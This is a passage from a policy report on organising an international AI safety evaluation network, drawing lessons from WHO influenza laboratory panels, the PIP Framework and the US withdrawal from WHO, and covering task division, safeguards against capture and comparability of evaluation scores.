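| 2012 | 163 | 82% | 88% |

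Accuracy rose between 2007 and 2010 even though the number of laboratories more than doubled. Since many of the later participants were new, the figures don't show how much the original 64 improved. Participation has kept growing, reaching 194 laboratories in 2024. About a quarter of them also took an optional test for drug resistance.

Most of the mistakes in mid-2010 came from a few laboratories. Fourteen of the 158 got at least two samples wrong, and four of those got more than half wrong. Overall, 86% of laboratories had a perfect score, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the same number of mistakes had fallen at random. The network can therefore concentrate its help on a small group.

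Telling a laboratory about its mistakes is not always enough. Of the 17 laboratories that gave wrong answers on H5 samples in 2010, nine had done so before. WHO uses the panels to identify which centres need training, and a hub for AI evaluation would have to do something similar with its partners. The hub could also stop relying on a partner for one kind of test until that partner's results improved.

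The early panels made the laboratories look better than they were because they contained RNA, the virus's genetic material, ready for PCR. In 2011 the organisers began to replace it with whole viruses inactivated with gamma rays, so participants had to extract the RNA first, as they do with a patient's sample. The share of participants with perfect scores fell from 86% to 77%. An AI network could make the same mistake if it sent partners finished transcripts to score, which would test their scoring but not whether they could elicit a dangerous ability. To test elicitation, the hub would need a model with an ability it already knew about.

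The choice of samples also affects scores. In 2012 the organisers included two difficult samples on a trial basis and left them out of the scores. Counting them would have lowered the share of laboratories with everything right from 82% to 67%.

Laboratories used a variety of PCR protocols in 2012, and the choice made little difference to whether they got the right answers. But older equipment or techniques could make a large difference. Five of the seven laboratories that used only conventional PCR to identify H5 missed it in a weak sample, compared with nine of the 152 that used real-time PCR, which measures DNA copies as they accumulate. AI partners could likewise keep their own prompts and harnesses, and panels would show which methods were failing.

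More recent figures are regional. In the Western Pacific, the share of national centres with fully correct results rose from 57.1% in 2007 to 84.2% in 2017, according to *Influenza virus detection*. PAHO (2025) reports 95.1% performance for the Americas on the 2024 panel but doesn't say what the percentage measures. In a separate European exercise in 2024, every laboratory identified the H5 subtype, but only 20 of 30 could detect H5N1 at very low concentrations, according to the EU's disease agency, ECDC.

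Repeating a test doesn't guarantee steady improvement. WHO runs similar panels for RSV, another respiratory virus. *Results From the Third and Fourth WHO External Quality Assessments* reports that the share of laboratories with perfect scores fell from 69.9% in 2021–22 to 60.8% in 2023–24. The samples changed between rounds, so the laboratories may not have become worse.

In all these panels, the laboratories don't know what is in the tubes but do know they are being tested, so they may take more care than they would on a busy winter day. An AI hub could avoid this problem by slipping a few transcripts with known answers into a partner's ordinary work.

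### Indonesia's refusal

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's network. The virus rarely infected people but killed many of those it did infect, and it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been giving its samples to foreign laboratories for free. It learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from one of its viruses, and it expected that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccine.

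Indonesia had good grounds for this fear. The world could make only a limited amount of pandemic vaccine, and richer countries were already signing contracts for it. WHO guidance from 2005 had also said laboratories would not pass samples outside the network without the permission of the country that supplied them. Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, argued that a country had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory.

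But withholding the samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without them, the collaborating centres were much less likely to notice if H5N1 became better at spreading between people, and less able to keep candidate vaccines up to date. Indonesia had little to bargain with besides the samples, and although it agreed in March 2007 to resume sharing them, it sent few while negotiations over new rules continued.

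Negotiations over the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework took four years. WHO's member states unanimously adopted it on 24 May 2011, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*. The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and gives equal importance to sharing the viruses and sharing the benefits that come from them.

Two standard contracts put this into practice. The first covers transfers within the network. A country that supplies a virus agrees that the network's laboratories may use it and pass it on, and neither side should seek intellectual property rights over the material. The second covers transfers to outside recipients, such as vaccine manufacturers, which must offer something in return. A large manufacturer chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced,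 reserving a similar share at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to producers in developing countries.

Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution (WHO, *PIP HLIP III 2024 2030 monitoring and evaluation factsheet*, 2026). Most of this money goes to improving preparedness in countries where it is weak, with smaller amounts for responding to the next pandemic and running the Framework (WHO, *Influenza*). Countries benefit from the contribution before a pandemic starts, whereas they may wait decades to benefit from the vaccine commitments.

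WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts of the second kind, $350 million in contributions and support for 86 countries. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Indonesia is now one of ten countries in its region with priority for funding from 2024 to 2030, according to fundsforNGOs (2025).

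Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the PIP Framework the "only functioning global access and benefit sharing system for public health". Huvos runs the system and so is not a neutral judge of it, but its contracts and payments are real achievements. Its vaccine commitments are still promises, because no influenza pandemic has tested them.

### What the Framework left unsolved

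Even if every manufacturer keeps its promise, 11% is a small share for low- and lower-middle-income countries, which are home to nearly half the world's population. If factories produced four billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would receive 440 million, enough to give 220 million people two doses each. Those countries would still be better off than Indonesia was in 2007, particularly if the doses arrived as factories made them rather than after richer countries had finished buying.

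A company's promise also does not bind its government, which could ban exports during a pandemic. The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same problem in its 2026 dispute over access to American models.

Critics also point to a growing gap in the Framework. Its obligations are tied to physical samples, but a company can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving the virus. If the sequence is public, the company may owe nothing under the second contract.

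Seasonal influenza and other diseases fall outside the Framework. A review for WHO discussed extending it to seasonal influenza. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, opposed a wider scope in *WHO WHA 70 item 12.5 Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, warning that it would worsen preparedness and add complexity. IFPMA had an interest in opposing the change, since its members would have had more obligations, but its concern about complexity is reasonable. National centres ship seasonal viruses all year, and negotiating over each shipment would slow them down. WHO's members have been working on a similar arrangement for other pathogens as an annex to their pandemic agreement. The annex was still unfinished at the end of April 2026 (WHO, 2026).

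An AI partner that contributes test tasks is in a weaker position than Indonesia was. Only Indonesia could supply the H5N1 viruses circulating there, but a hub that lost Kenya's fraud tasks could probably find someone else to write new ones, though they might be less realistic. A partner should therefore agree on terms before handing over its tasks. It could ask for the right to rerun the tests, early access to results in its own languages, or computing time. The terms should also cover tasks adapted from the originals. Otherwise a hub or developer could study ten Kenyan examples, write a hundred similar ones and owe Kenya nothing, much as a vaccine company can work from a virus's genetic sequence instead of a physical sample.

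### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO, accusing it of being under China's control. The withdrawal took effect a year later. One of the seven collaborating centres is part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, so the decision threatened one of the network's main laboratories as well as its funding.

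The effects began long before the formal exit. In early 2025, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, WHO had heard nothing from CDC since 24 January, and CDC had stopped reporting influenza data through the usual international channels. From February to July, CDC received 427 samples from 12 countries, 60% fewer samples and 65% fewer countries than in the same months of 2024. CDC normally also receives about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses from the network, but only two had arrived by the end of August.

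Michigan Public's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) attributes these figures to Demetre Daskalakis, who ran CDC's centre for respiratory diseases until he resigned that August. CDC did not respond to questions about the figures. Daskalakis was a critic of the administration by then, but WHO also reported that shipments to the whole network were down.

One reason was money, since WHO usually pays to ship many of the samples and the US withdrawal left its budget roughly $1 billion short. Another was trust. Daskalakis said that national centres no longer knew whether the CDC in Atlanta would share its data with them (New England Public Media, 2025). The network had also depended on American money indirectly, since countries with CDC funding for influenza work had supplied about 71% of the specimens in WHO's vaccine consultations in earlier years.

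By February 2026 the supply of samples had recovered. WHO said that countries were sharing more samples after efforts by the laboratories, and that many high-income countries had paid for their own shipments so that WHO could spend its money on poorer countries. Michigan Public also quotes Daniel Jernigan, another former CDC official, who warned that the recovery "does not mean things are back to normal". Countries that step in during an emergency may be less willing to pay every year.

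The Atlanta centre stayed in the network. CDC staff joined the February meeting online, and the US government said the staff would share surveillance data and technical expertise. Jernigan worried that they would have less influence by attending online, and that the other members would have less reason to choose strains circulating in the United States. The vaccine recommended in February still included a variant that had caused many American cases and a virus from Pennsylvania that CDC had analysed.

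CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the September recommendations again included viruses named after Missouri and Pennsylvania. Influenza viruses are named for where they were collected, so these names suggest that American samples still reach the network, but they don't show whether American scientists have kept their influence. That month, CDC began merging its influenza and COVID-19 divisions. CIDRAP's *CDC merges its flu, COVID divisions to ‘strengthen operational efficiency’* reports that the plan predates the withdrawal and includes no staff cuts.

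Formal membership is a poor guide to who does the work. The United States left WHO but still analyses viruses for its influenza network. It also belongs to the International Network of AI institutes but took no part in the July 2025 testing exercise. An AI hub should therefore track what each member contributes, including money that passes through another member's budget.

The influenza network could cope with the loss because the other collaborating centres could analyse samples and other countries could pay for postage. AI institutes could similarly cover for a missing member that had supplied translators, software or computing power, but they could not replace the United States as a source of models.

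## Which evaluation tasks to centralise and which to spread

In most of the older networks, the centre supplies what is expensive to set up and the same for every member. CIMMYT sends out seed, the drug safety hubs write code, one ethics board reviews each cancer trial's protocol, and a few influenza laboratories have the equipment to study a virus in full. Partners do the work that must be done locally, such as growing a crop or taking a swab. CGIAR's centres study different crops and problems, so they have less to share, and they have argued for decades about how much power the centre should have.

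The older networks spread much of their work because they had no choice. Breeders have to test wheat in the climate where farmers will plant it, and most patient records have to stay where they are. AI evaluation is less tied to location, since testers in Nairobi and Singapore can send the same prompts to the same model on the same server. An AI network therefore has to decide, task by task, which work to centralise and which to spread.

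### Five tests

A network can ask five questions about each task:

- Is the fixed cost high?
- Is the material dangerous or secret?
- Does the answer depend on local knowledge?
- Would a shared error go unnoticed?
- Who can grant access to the model?

Tasks with a high fixed cost are better suited to the hub, because members that share a test harness pay to build it only once. They save less if each partner has to do a lot of work before it can use what the hub sends, as partners in the drug networks do when they convert their records.

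Dangerous or secret material is best kept at a few sites, because each extra copy of a question about making a pathogen adds to the risk of a leak. But one site is too few, because it can have an accident, as AISI, the UK institute, did in 2026.

Tasks that need local knowledge are better suited to partners. One test is whether a stranger with the complete transcript could get the answer right. Anyone with the technical training can check whether an agent found a hidden string of text, but it takes someone who knows Malay to notice that a Malay prompt asked the model to "copy" handwriting when the English version said "forge".

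Evaluation work needs a second team when a shared error would be hard to spot, even though this means duplicating work. For example, if a shared set of prompts fails to draw out an ability the model has, every partner gets the same low score and has no reason to doubt it. By contrast, if a harness crashes for every partner, they all know within minutes.

An evaluation task can only go to an organisation with access to the model, even if another organisation would do it better. A hub with excellent staff and tools still can't test an unreleased model if the developer or its government refuses access. Access is not an obstacle for models that anyone can download.

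The reasons for centralising a task often conflict with the reasons for spreading it. Bioweapons questions are expensive to write and dangerous to share, which favours keeping them at very few sites, but an unnoticed error in them would do great harm, which favours a second opinion. Danger and access should limit which partners can take on a task. A network shouldn't send pathogen questions to an insecure partner just because it is cheaper. Within those limits, the network can weigh cost, local knowledge and the risk of a shared error against each other.

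### A home for each task

The table applies the tests to nine tasks. The last column is a judgement of how good the supporting evidence is and how well it carries over to AI.

| Task | Deciding tests | Recommended home | Supporting case | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Local knowledge | Hub keeps a short common list and partners add their own | Kenya's fraud tasks; CGIAR's donors | Weak |
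| Dangerous-domain tasks | Danger, shared error | Two or three secure sites under different governments | Influenza laboratories; AISI's pause | Moderate |
| Language and context tasks | Local knowledge | Partners | Joint testing exercises; wheat trials | Strong |
| Test software | Fixed cost | Hub, with one partner keeping its own prompts and scoring | Drug safety networks; AISI's Inspect | Strong on cost, weak on the second version |
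| Model runs | Access, shared error | Hub runs a baseline; partners repeat part of it and run their own tests | July 2025 cybersecurity tests | Weak |
| Scoring | Local knowledge, shared error | Speakers of the language, with a central panel rescoring a sample | Joint testing exercises; clinical trials | Moderate |
| Interpretation | Shared error | Two teams working separately | Repeated drug safety analyses | Weak |
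| Publication | Access | Each evaluator publishes its own results and the hub a joint report | Sentinel; METR's agreements with developers | Weak |
| Retesting | Fixed cost, access | Hub decides when; sites with access do the work | Central ethics review of cancer trials | Moderate on speed, weak on who tests |

Language tasks are the clearest case for giving work to partners. Native speakers in the joint exercises caught faults that the lead institute would have missed, and the wheat trials show how badly results from one place can predict results in another.

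Retesting involves deciding when a model needs new tests and then running them. Central ethics review let hospitals restart cancer trials much sooner after a change, and an AI hub with the authority to order a retest could also save time when a developer updates its model. But the ethics board only approved changes, so its record doesn't help us decide who should run the new tests.

To choose risks, the network could copy CGIAR's recent approach to data, in which every centre reports a few core variables and can add its own. If the common list had five risks and each of ten partners added two, the network would cover up to 25 risks, but no partner would have to test more than seven. The network could then regularly include tasks like Kenya's on mobile-money fraud. Adan and colleagues examined three multilingual safety projects with African participants, and only Kenya's tasks introduced risks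 defined from an African context.

### The disputed rows

The argument for having one institute run the models is that the settings stay the same and the other institutes don't need their own agreements with developers. But Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the model, lead at least one strand and have the right to publish. They draw on AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, which calls for access that allows at least open-ended queries, and for enough computing power to explore.

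The best reason to let partners run models may be that they can experiment while writing tasks. People who write fraud tasks learn what makes a task difficult by trying it on a model, seeing the model refuse and rewording it. If Kenya's task-writers could not query the agents in July 2025, they had to guess which wording would work.

Partners can practise on models that are already public and leave testing before release to the few sites that developers trust. The equipment need not be expensive. The South African project SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used its institutions' own hardware and some commercial cloud services. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as high, but it relied on volunteer annotators, which limited its scale.

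The recommended compromise is based on the cybersecurity tests of July 2025, in which three institutes ran a common baseline before varying their settings. The evidence for it is weak because it comes from one exercise on two open models.

The joint exercises are better evidence on scoring than the clinical trials, which compared treatments, whereas a safety evaluation often reports a single rate. In the exercises, the automated judges' errors varied by language, which favours human annotators who speak the language being tested. But annotators also differed in strictness, so a central panel should rescore a sample without seeing the original verdicts.

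Partners should also be able to reject a shared judge. The hub could let each partner check the judge on a few hundred responses in its own language, and use human scorers for that language if the judge misses too many unacceptable responses. Japan's check in February 2025 found that the judge missed many of them, which would have been enough to justify rejecting it.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels of cooperation between AISI and the EU's AI Office: collaborating on a shared task, coordinating to avoid overlap, keeping each other informed, and working separately. It recommends separate work when an evaluation needs sensitive information or special access to a model. This protects secrets, but if nobody compares results, neither body will learn that its method missed something. They could keep their test questions private and share their conclusions,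 such as whether a model gave useful help with a particular step.

Few countries could host such a site. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference. At most nine (fewer than 40%) had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and related safety tests. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss classified work. It also doesn't show whether a country could keep pathogen questions safe, so the number of suitable hosts could be smaller.

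In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggest that the two institutes recognise each other's results, but also, in some tension with this, that both interpret some results when the methods are uncertain. Mutual recognition saves money because the second institute accepts the first one's answer, but it is safe only once the institutes know that they usually agree. Qiao and colleagues sensibly propose starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then moving gradually towards recognition.

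Until then, a second interpretation is a safeguard that takes little effort, because a team can reread the existing logs without new access to the model. That is the main argument for it, since the evidence from repeated drug safety studies is thin.

### What sharing saves and what it weakens

Suppose a test suite takes 100 person-days to build, and each partner needs another 15 to install and adapt it. Ten partners sharing one suite would need 100 + 10 × 15 = 250 person-days, a quarter of the 1,000 they would need if each built its own. Sharing saves labour even with two partners, who would need 130 person-days instead of 200.

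The saving depends on how much adaptation each partner has to do. With ten partners, there is no saving if each needs 90 days for adaptation, because 100 + 10 × 90 is also 1,000. Installing a harness should take far less time. Translating every task and tool into a new language, checking the translations and training annotators could come much closer to 90 days. This is another reason to treat language tasks separately from software.

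Sharing also has a cost that doesn't appear in the person-days. Suppose two evaluators each miss a certain hazard 30% of the time. The chance that both miss it is:

chance both miss = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each one misses the hazard, and c is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). If p is 0.3 and their errors are independent, both miss the hazard 9% of the time (0.3²). If c is 0.5, both miss it 19.5% of the time (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7).

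If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a hazard and their errors are independent, using both reduces the chance of missing it by 21 percentage points, to 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 10.5 points. Sharing tools saves a network money on each evaluation, but it makes repeating the evaluation less useful because evaluators with the same tools tend to make the same errors.

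Ten partners can keep most of the saving from a shared suite and still have a real second opinion if nine share the suite and the tenth builds its own. This takes 100 + 9 × 15 + 100 = 335 person-days, which is 85 more than full sharing but only about a third of what ten separate suites would take.

An option that takes less work is to share only the parts whose failures are easy to see. Suppose 70 of the 100 days go on connecting models, running tools and keeping logs, and 30 go on prompts and scoring. One partner could use the shared software but redo the prompts and scoring, which would raise the total from 250 days to 280. Its errors would still partly overlap with everyone else's, because hidden faults in the software would affect them all. But mistakes in prompts and scoring are the most likely to make an unsafe model look safe.

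Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplication in such a young field. Sharing a bad plan can also make it harder to correct, since several institutes may already have built on it. A hub could reduce that risk by setting a review date for each shared tool, after which partners have to decide again whether to use it.

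### Dividing the work by theme or region

The simplest proposal is for institutes to specialise. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests that countries could eventually divide the work by geography or theme. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the example of one institute concentrating on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, while another measures how much models help people with dangerous biology. Belfield thinks this could be more efficient than each institute spending a little on every concern.

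CSIS also favours dividing the work by comparative advantage rather than equally. In 2024 it thought the American, British and Singaporean institutes could take on more, while Kenya and Australia could contribute in more specialised ways. The joint exercises have partly followed this plan, although Australia went beyond a specialised role by running models in the two later ones.

Specialising by theme does well on fixed cost and danger but badly on shared error and access. If AISI had been the only member working on cybersecurity, its pause in August 2026 would have left nobody to do that work. Putting two members on each theme would remedy this. With five themes and ten members, that would take ten specialist teams, one per member, compared with 50 if every member covered every theme.

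Specialisation can also be unfair. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues argue that it works when both sides benefit equally. If one institute's results or tools are relevant only in its own country, its partner has given up part of its own programme for little in return. Cybersecurity work probably benefits both sides, because the same attack works in many countries, but a study of how a model handles one country's election law would mainly benefit that country.

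Dividing the work by region suits tasks that depend on language and local context. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute that would be the continent's hub for research, testing and training, with its own access to advanced computing. This would spread the fixed cost over many countries, most of which could not afford their own institute. The hub would still need partners across the continent, since checking answers in Kiswahili and Yoruba requires speakers of each language. It would also depend on developers or other institutes for work on unreleased models, which it would not automatically have access to.

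Qiao and colleagues suggest instead dividing responsibility according to who controls the model, who has the information and who is able to respond. This makes sense for fixing faults, because only the developer can change a closed model, but it would be a poor way to assign testing, since the developer has the most control and also the most to lose if faults are found. Their report partly avoids this problem by leaving independent testing to research institutions and specialist evaluators. Its contributors include people from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu.

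### Tiers, a secretariat and graded secrets

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written before the network's first meeting, proposed three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members, those with newer programmes would be non-voting associates, and companies, universities and others could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats for other core members.

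The membership tiers would help with dangerous evaluations, because the network could require strong security from core members before giving them full access to shared resources. They would help less with evaluations that need local knowledge, since a country can have excellent linguists but no established institute. The proposal would open working groups to associates and some observers, which could solve this problem if the groups had a real say in how their members' languages are tested.

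The case for permanent seats has weakened. Under the proposal, the United States would probably still hold one, even though it took no part in the July 2025 exercise and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as having withdrawn from joint testing commitments. The same paper calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh for a group that still publishes guidance on methods, but it fairly describes joint testing since July 2025.

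CSIS would instead give members influence in proportion to what they contribute. That rewards work, but much depends on how the network measures contributions. CSIS put AISI's budget at about $65 million a year in 2024 and most others at around $10 million. If one member spent $65 million, nine spent $10 million each and votes were proportional to spending, the biggest spender would have 42% of the votes and need only two allies for a majority. A month of a translator's work in Nairobi would earn very little influence. Counting staff time and accepted test tasks would be fairer, though harder to audit. CSIS, which received funding from Microsoft for its report, also argued that the United States should aim to lead.

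Developers may care less about an institute's formal position in a network than about the quality of its work. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that some developers said they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but if it is right, a network can't get a member access to models just by giving it a higher position.

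Thurnherr sorts information rather than members, by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful system. The paper considers this from the British and American institutes' point of view.

| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, test software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole Network |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, early research, results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
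| "High trust" | Results before release, model access, cyber incidents at developers | Don't share with the Network; perhaps share with one trusted ally |

These tiers fit the task table well. Test software belongs with the hub partly because it can be shared safely, and tasks too dangerous to share belong at a few sites. The weakness is in the top tier, because most members would never see pre-release results in time, and those are the most useful results for preventing harm.

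The scheme also assumes that the UK has information to share, which was less true during the access dispute of September 2026. Britain's renewed agreement with Canada allows the kind of exchange between trusted allies that Thurnherr had in mind. A network could go a little further and let members with access briefly warn all the others that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, without saying how.

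### India's hub and its cells

India, which does not belong to the International Network, has set up its institute as a hub with partners. The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says that universities and private companies will join the hub and take up projects. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the government programme behind the institute, invited partners to apply. Each partner would set up a "cell" to do the work that the hub allocates, mainly according to the partner's expertise and what it has offered to do. The hub can change a partner's work as needs change.

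This arrangement does well on local knowledge because Indian universities could cover Hindi and Telugu, which the International Network tested in July 2025 without an Indian member. Applicants must already have the necessary infrastructure, so a partner that left could probably continue some of its work. All the hub's partners also work under one government and one set of laws, an advantage that an international hub lacks.

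Having a central hub assign work to partner cells has two weak points, design authority and conflicts of interest. Partners can propose areas of work, but the hub decides who does what, so a cell could end up running tests it did not help design. Companies and start-ups can also apply. A firm that sells AI systems could help write software, but it shouldn't score its own product or a competitor's. Adan, Guest and Araujo would limit companies to working groups where their expertise is most useful and keep them out of any group that sets priorities.

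It is too early to judge how well the cells work. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the hub and its partners as working on tools and frameworks. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece from October, suggests that not everyone is satisfied with the existing arrangement.

### Safeguards against capture

A funder, a dominant member or a developer could come to control any of these arrangements. Pooled funds, rotating leads, publication rights and a second site with access to models would make that harder.

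Pooled funds are most important where evaluators would otherwise depend on the companies they test. Masakhane, an African research community, used free OpenAI credits for Uhura, a benchmark on which it tested OpenAI and Anthropic models. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, depended on credits from five providers, each with its own application and time limit. Adan and colleagues don't suggest that this changed any results, but a team that needs new credits every year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the provider. A common fund could buy model usage for all partners, so they wouldn't have to ask providers for credits.

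Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest that members could eventually pay according to a formula based on factors such as economic size. They would also consider letting companies and charities sponsor particular projects, under strong transparency rules. CGIAR's experience is a warning against such sponsorship, because donors who paid for individual projects also chose much of the research agenda. If companies contribute, they should pay into the common fund without choosing the project.

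The fund should last several years. All 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no documented computing power of its own. CGIAR's reviewers thought joint programmes needed at least 30–35% pooled money, which is a reasonable but untested starting point for an AI network. Pooling also gives power to whoever distributes the money, so a committee independent of the hub should make the grants.

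Rotating the lead of each testing strand would stop one institute from setting the rules every time. CSIS objects that rotating leadership can be ineffective and can favour whichever country holds it. This is a good argument against rotating the whole hub, which would have to move its software and staff every year or two. It is a weaker argument against rotating strand leads, because the hub would maintain the tools and the previous lead could stay on as deputy for one round to pass on what it had learned.

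If each exercise had two strands, all ten members could lead a strand within five exercises. The three published exercises were about four months apart, so at that pace a full rotation would take about a year and a half. But Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025, so rotation would do little unless joint testing started again.

Developers often control the terms of access, so an evaluator should agree with the developer before testing that the developer can remove trade secrets and dangerous details within a fixed period, but can't change the conclusions or stop publication. Partners need the same protection from the hub. Kenyan staff co-authored both later joint reports, but co-authors usually have to agree on one text, so a partner should also be free to publish its own analysis when it disagrees.

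Developers' refusals to give access should also be published. When a developer denies AISI access to a model before release, no mechanism requires anyone to inform Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A network could keep a public register of each request, its date and the developer's answer. This would prevent people from mistaking the lack of a published result for a clean one, though it wouldn't force a company to cooperate. If a government had told the company to refuse, the entry should record that where the law allows.

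A second site protects the network if the first loses access to models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that London was, for now, the best place for independent reviews of dangerous models, noting that AISI was the only tester outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic judged that model too dangerous to release. The article, by a Google-funded policy fellow, also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. The White House request in September supports Bradley's doubt, because it led AISI, the best-placed evaluator, to lose access to new models.

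The formula for missed hazards can also be used to choose the second site. Suppose each of two sites has a 20% chance of losing access in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that both lose it in the same year is 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, that chance rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Two foreign institutes that depend on Washington's consent would tend to lose access together. An American evaluator and a foreign one are a better pair, because a restriction on foreigners would affect only one of them.

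The EU's AI Office is a promising candidate for the foreign site. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that the Office has legal guarantees of access that most other institutes lack. A developer would therefore find it harder to refuse the Office than to refuse AISI. Those guarantees might not cover a model offered only to American organisations, and they wouldn't override an American export ban.

Adan, Guest and Araujo advise against giving the whole Network access before release. The information is too sensitive, companies may prefer to choose whom they share it with, and the Network lacks the leverage over developers that the American and British governments have. Two or three separate agreements avoid most of these problems. But each site would have to run real tests in ordinary years, because a reserve team that had never used a developer's system would spend much of a ten-day access period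 learning how it worked.

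## Keeping results comparable across partners

Suppose a hub and one of its partners test the same model, and the hub reports a success rate of 40% while the partner reports 52%. One of them may have made a mistake, or both may have run the test competently but differently. The network has to find out which before anyone relies on either figure.

### Why careful evaluators disagree

Two evaluators who name the same model in their reports may have tested versions that differ in ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack.

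The same model can perform differently on different servers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network's guide for evaluators, warns that hosting companies may limit how much text a model can read at once or store its internal numbers less precisely. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness, partly because servers process requests in batches.

Prompts and tools affect scores because a model that refuses a task or can't open a file gets the same zero as one that lacks the ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts, which found both refusals and faulty tool use. If one harness provokes more refusals than another, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to ability.

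The best recent measurements concern how many tokens a model may use and how many answers it may submit. McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one harness. They gave the models larger token budgets than published tests usually do and let them submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points.

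| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
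| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap because a larger budget leaves room for more answers, so a reader shouldn't add them. The budget gains on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems.

Some of the gain from repeated answers comes from the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, but a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't always tell which one is right. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The gain also depends on whether the model is told if each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it, so two evaluators who differ only in this choice could report scores about 16 points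 apart.

Evaluators also decide how many separate attempts to count. If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When evaluators allow different numbers of attempts per task, a reader can't convert one evaluator's score into another's without the results for each task. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score 30% with one attempt and 83% with five, if one success counts as solving the task. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others would score 30% either way.

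How much a larger token budget improves results depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The table shows almost no gain on the same two benchmarks because its comparison starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens.

Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One of its cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

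In July 2025 the institutes had found almost no benefit from doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Both findings can be right because, as AISI explained in an earlier post, many models until recently lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so they wasted most of the extra tokens. A setting can therefore matter a great deal even if it made no difference in an earlier round of tests.

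The joint exercises showed that the choice of judge can also change a score considerably. Even if two evaluators matched every setting, their results would still differ by a few points by chance.

### What the current guidance settles

The Network's guide, completed in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its most useful idea for a hub and its partners is to separate how evaluators obtain a model's answers from how they score them. NAAIMES wants scoring to always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

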